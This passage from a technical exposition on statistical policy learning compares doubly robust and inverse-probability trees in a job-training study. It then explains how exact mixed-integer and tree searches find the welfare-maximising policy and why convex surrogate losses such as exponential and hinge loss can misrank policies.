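There is good evidence that the depth-2 doubly robust tree beats random assignment, since its estimated advantage is 3.5 standard errors above zero with estimated propensities and 2.9 with the true shares. The evidence is weaker for the depth-2 inverse-probability tree, whose advantage is only 1.7 standard errors above zero with estimated propensities and 1.0 with the true shares.

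The evidence that one of these methods beats the other is weaker. Both estimates come from the same people, so the standard error of the \$48 gap depends on how often the two policies disagree. If they disagree about a share $d$ of people, the standard error is roughly $2\sqrt d\times26$ dollars. At $d = 1/4$ the gap is 1.8 standard errors, and it passes the usual threshold of 1.96 only if $d$ is below about 22%. At depth 1 the two kinds of score differ by a negligible \$3.

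Athey and Wager prefer the depth-2 doubly robust tree to the depth-1 tree, but the evidence for this preference is weak. The two trees learned from the full data assign the same treatment to at least three quarters of people, so the standard error of the \$23 gap between them is at most about \$26.

An earlier analysis of the same data is another reason for caution. In a draft from December 2018, Athey and Wager used a heuristic search for the best tree instead of an exact one. They estimated an improvement of \$73 for the depth-2 inverse-probability tree, compared with \$43 in the published paper. The change in search method may not explain the whole drop, because the plug-in rule involves no tree search and its estimate also fell, from \$95 to \$77.

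The draft also reports the ten trees that the depth-1 doubly robust method learned, each with one fold left out. Six treat high-school graduates, and four treat people with children. This instability matters little for regret if the two rules are about equally good, but it would matter to an official who had to explain why the programme favours graduates. Athey and Wager note that cross-validation evaluates the learning procedure, not the particular policy it produced.

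The bound based on the standard error is no more useful here than it was for the JTPA study. Trees of depth 1 can select at most $2\times28\times19{,}170$ different sets of people for treatment, which gives a regret bound of \$137 per quarter. The bound for depth 2 is \$239, more than five times the best tree's estimated gain over a coin flip. Neither figure includes the error from estimating the scores.

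### Finding the best policy

All these guarantees assume that the software solves the weighted classification problem exactly. That can be hard because estimated welfare stays constant until a change in the policy moves someone across the boundary, and then it jumps. Its gradient is zero between jumps, so gradient-based methods can't maximise it.

Quadrant rules are easy, since a computer can simply try all 630,000. For linear rules, Kitagawa and Tetenov use mixed-integer programming, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $s_i$ be person $i$'s eligibility score, which is linear in the coefficients $\beta$, and let $C_i$ be larger than any value that $|s_i|$ can take. The problem is to choose $\beta$ and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ to

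$$\text{maximise } \sum_i\Gamma_iz_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{s_i}{C_i} < z_i \le 1+\frac{s_i}{C_i},\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The left inequality forces $z_i$ to be 1 when $s_i$ is zero or positive, and the right one forces it to be 0 when $s_i$ is negative. So $z_i$ indicates whether the policy treats person $i$. Everything else in the problem is linear, so standard solvers can handle it. An earlier formulation for a similar problem used only one of the two inequalities for each person. Including both cut computing time by a factor of 10 to 40 in Kitagawa and Tetenov's applications.

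The approach extends to rules with several linear scores by adding more zero-or-one variables. When places are limited, the solver works through a sequence of problems, each with a different cap on how many people in the sample the policy may treat. The confidence intervals require solving a similar problem for each resampled data set, but these can be solved in parallel.

Large problems can still take too long to solve. In *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) say that solving the mixed-integer programme directly may be impractical for linear policies with several treatments and clipped weights. They instead solve a series of smaller integer programmes that improve the policy step by step.

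Decision trees allow a different exact search. The best single split on a covariate can be found in one pass by sorting people by that covariate and keeping a running total of their scores. For a tree of depth 2, the search tries every possible first split and finds the best second split on each side. With 28 continuous covariates and 19,170 people, this means up to 290 billion combinations, and a third level would multiply that number by another 537,000. Covariates with few distinct values reduce these counts considerably. Athey and Wager use their package policytree for the exact search. For deeper trees, the package offers a mix of exact and greedy search, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

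A greedy search picks the best first split without considering later splits, so it can miss a good tree. Suppose training helps parents who finished school and non-parents who did not, and harms the other two groups by the same amount. If all four groups are equally large, splitting on either covariate alone leaves an average effect of zero on both sides. A greedy search would therefore not split, although a depth-2 tree would treat exactly the people who benefit.

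A policy that only approximately maximises estimated welfare still has a regret guarantee. If its estimated welfare is within $\delta$ of the maximum, the middle bracket in the proof of the upper bound is at most $\delta$ instead of zero, so the regret bound rises by at most $\delta$. Mixed-integer solvers usually output such a $\delta$ when they stop early, but a greedy search does not.

### What convex surrogates lose

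Many machine-learning methods avoid the hard search by replacing the count of mistakes with a smoother penalty. They learn a function $f$ and treat people with $f(x)\ge0$. If $\ell_i$ is 1 for a person with a positive score and −1 otherwise, they minimise

$$\sum_i|\Gamma_i|\;\phi\big(\ell_i\,f(X_i)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is convex. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max\{0,1-a\}$, and the boosting method AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, $\phi(a) = e^{-a}$.

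With enough data, both losses lead to the first-best policy if the class contains it. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* shows that most surrogate losses can fail when the class excludes that policy. Suppose a fair coin assigned training, the outcome is 1/2 for people who found a job and −1/2 for everyone else, and the policy must be "treat if $x$ is at least $t$".

| $x$ | Share of people | Effect on chance of a job | Contribution to welfare | Contribution under exponential loss |
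|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +0.8 | +0.16 | +0.080 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | −0.20 | −0.042 |
| 2 | 30% | +0.6 | +0.18 | +0.060 |

The first-best policy treats $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, which no threshold rule can do. The best threshold rule treats only $x = 2$ and gains 0.18, while treating everyone gains 0.14. Exponential loss reverses this order because it replaces an effect of size $\tau$ with $1-\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, which makes the gains 0.060 for treating only $x = 2$ and 0.098 for treating everyone. An effect of 0.4 then gets only about a fifth of the weight of an effect of 0.8, so the harm to the large middle group no longer outweighs the benefit to the group at $x = 0$.

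Hinge loss weights each effect in proportion to its size, so it ranks all policies correctly. The paper proves that a surrogate ranks every set of policies correctly in every population only if it weights effects this way, and among the common surrogates only hinge loss does.

However, this result allows $f$ to be any function whose sign gives a permitted policy. The set of such functions is not convex, so the computational advantage disappears. Restricting $f$ to a convex set, such as linear functions, can reintroduce the error. In the example, when $f$ lies between −1 and 1, minimising hinge loss means maximising $0.16f(0)-0.20f(1)+0.18f(2)$. If $f$ is linear, $f(1)$ is the average of $f(0)$ and $f(2)$, so the expression becomes $0.06f(0)+0.08f(2)$. Its maximum is at $f(0) = f(2) = 1$, which treats everyone. If $f$ can be any non-decreasing function, the maximum is at $f(0) = f(1) = -1$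 and $f(2) = 1$, which is the best threshold rule.

Minimising hinge loss over a set of functions finds the best policy in $\Pi$ if the set meets two conditions. First, for every function $f$ in the set and every $t$ above −1 and up to 1, $\{x: f(x)\ge t\}$ must be the treated set of a policy in $\Pi$. Second, for every policy in $\Pi$, the set must include the function that equals 1 where the policy treats and −1 elsewhere. The first condition makes each $f$ an average of permitted policies, which cannot do better than the best of them, and the second lets the method reach that best policy. Non-decreasing functions meet both conditions for monotone rules, so a linear programme can find the best monotone rule and is much easier to solve than a mixed-integer programme.

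The method needs an exact minimiser of the hinge loss. Suppose two equally common groups have effects of +1 at $x = 1$ and −1 at $x = 2$. Treating everyone and treating no one are the best threshold rules. A function with $f(1) = -0.001$ and $f(2) = 0.001$ has almost the lowest possible hinge loss, but it treats only the people whom training harms. One remedy, based on the averaging argument, is to try every cut-off $t$ instead of only zero and keep the policy with the highest estimated welfare. At least one of these policies must be nearly optimal, because their average welfare is.

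This shortcut does not extend to the classes in the two job-training studies. If a convex set of functions contains the ±1 functions of two policies, it also contains their average, which equals 1 only where both policies assign treatment. The first condition then requires $\Pi$ to contain the intersection of any two of its treated sets. Monotone rules have this property, but linear rules, quadrant rules and trees of fixed depth do not. For these classes, the exact searches are still the way to find the policy that the regret bounds describe.
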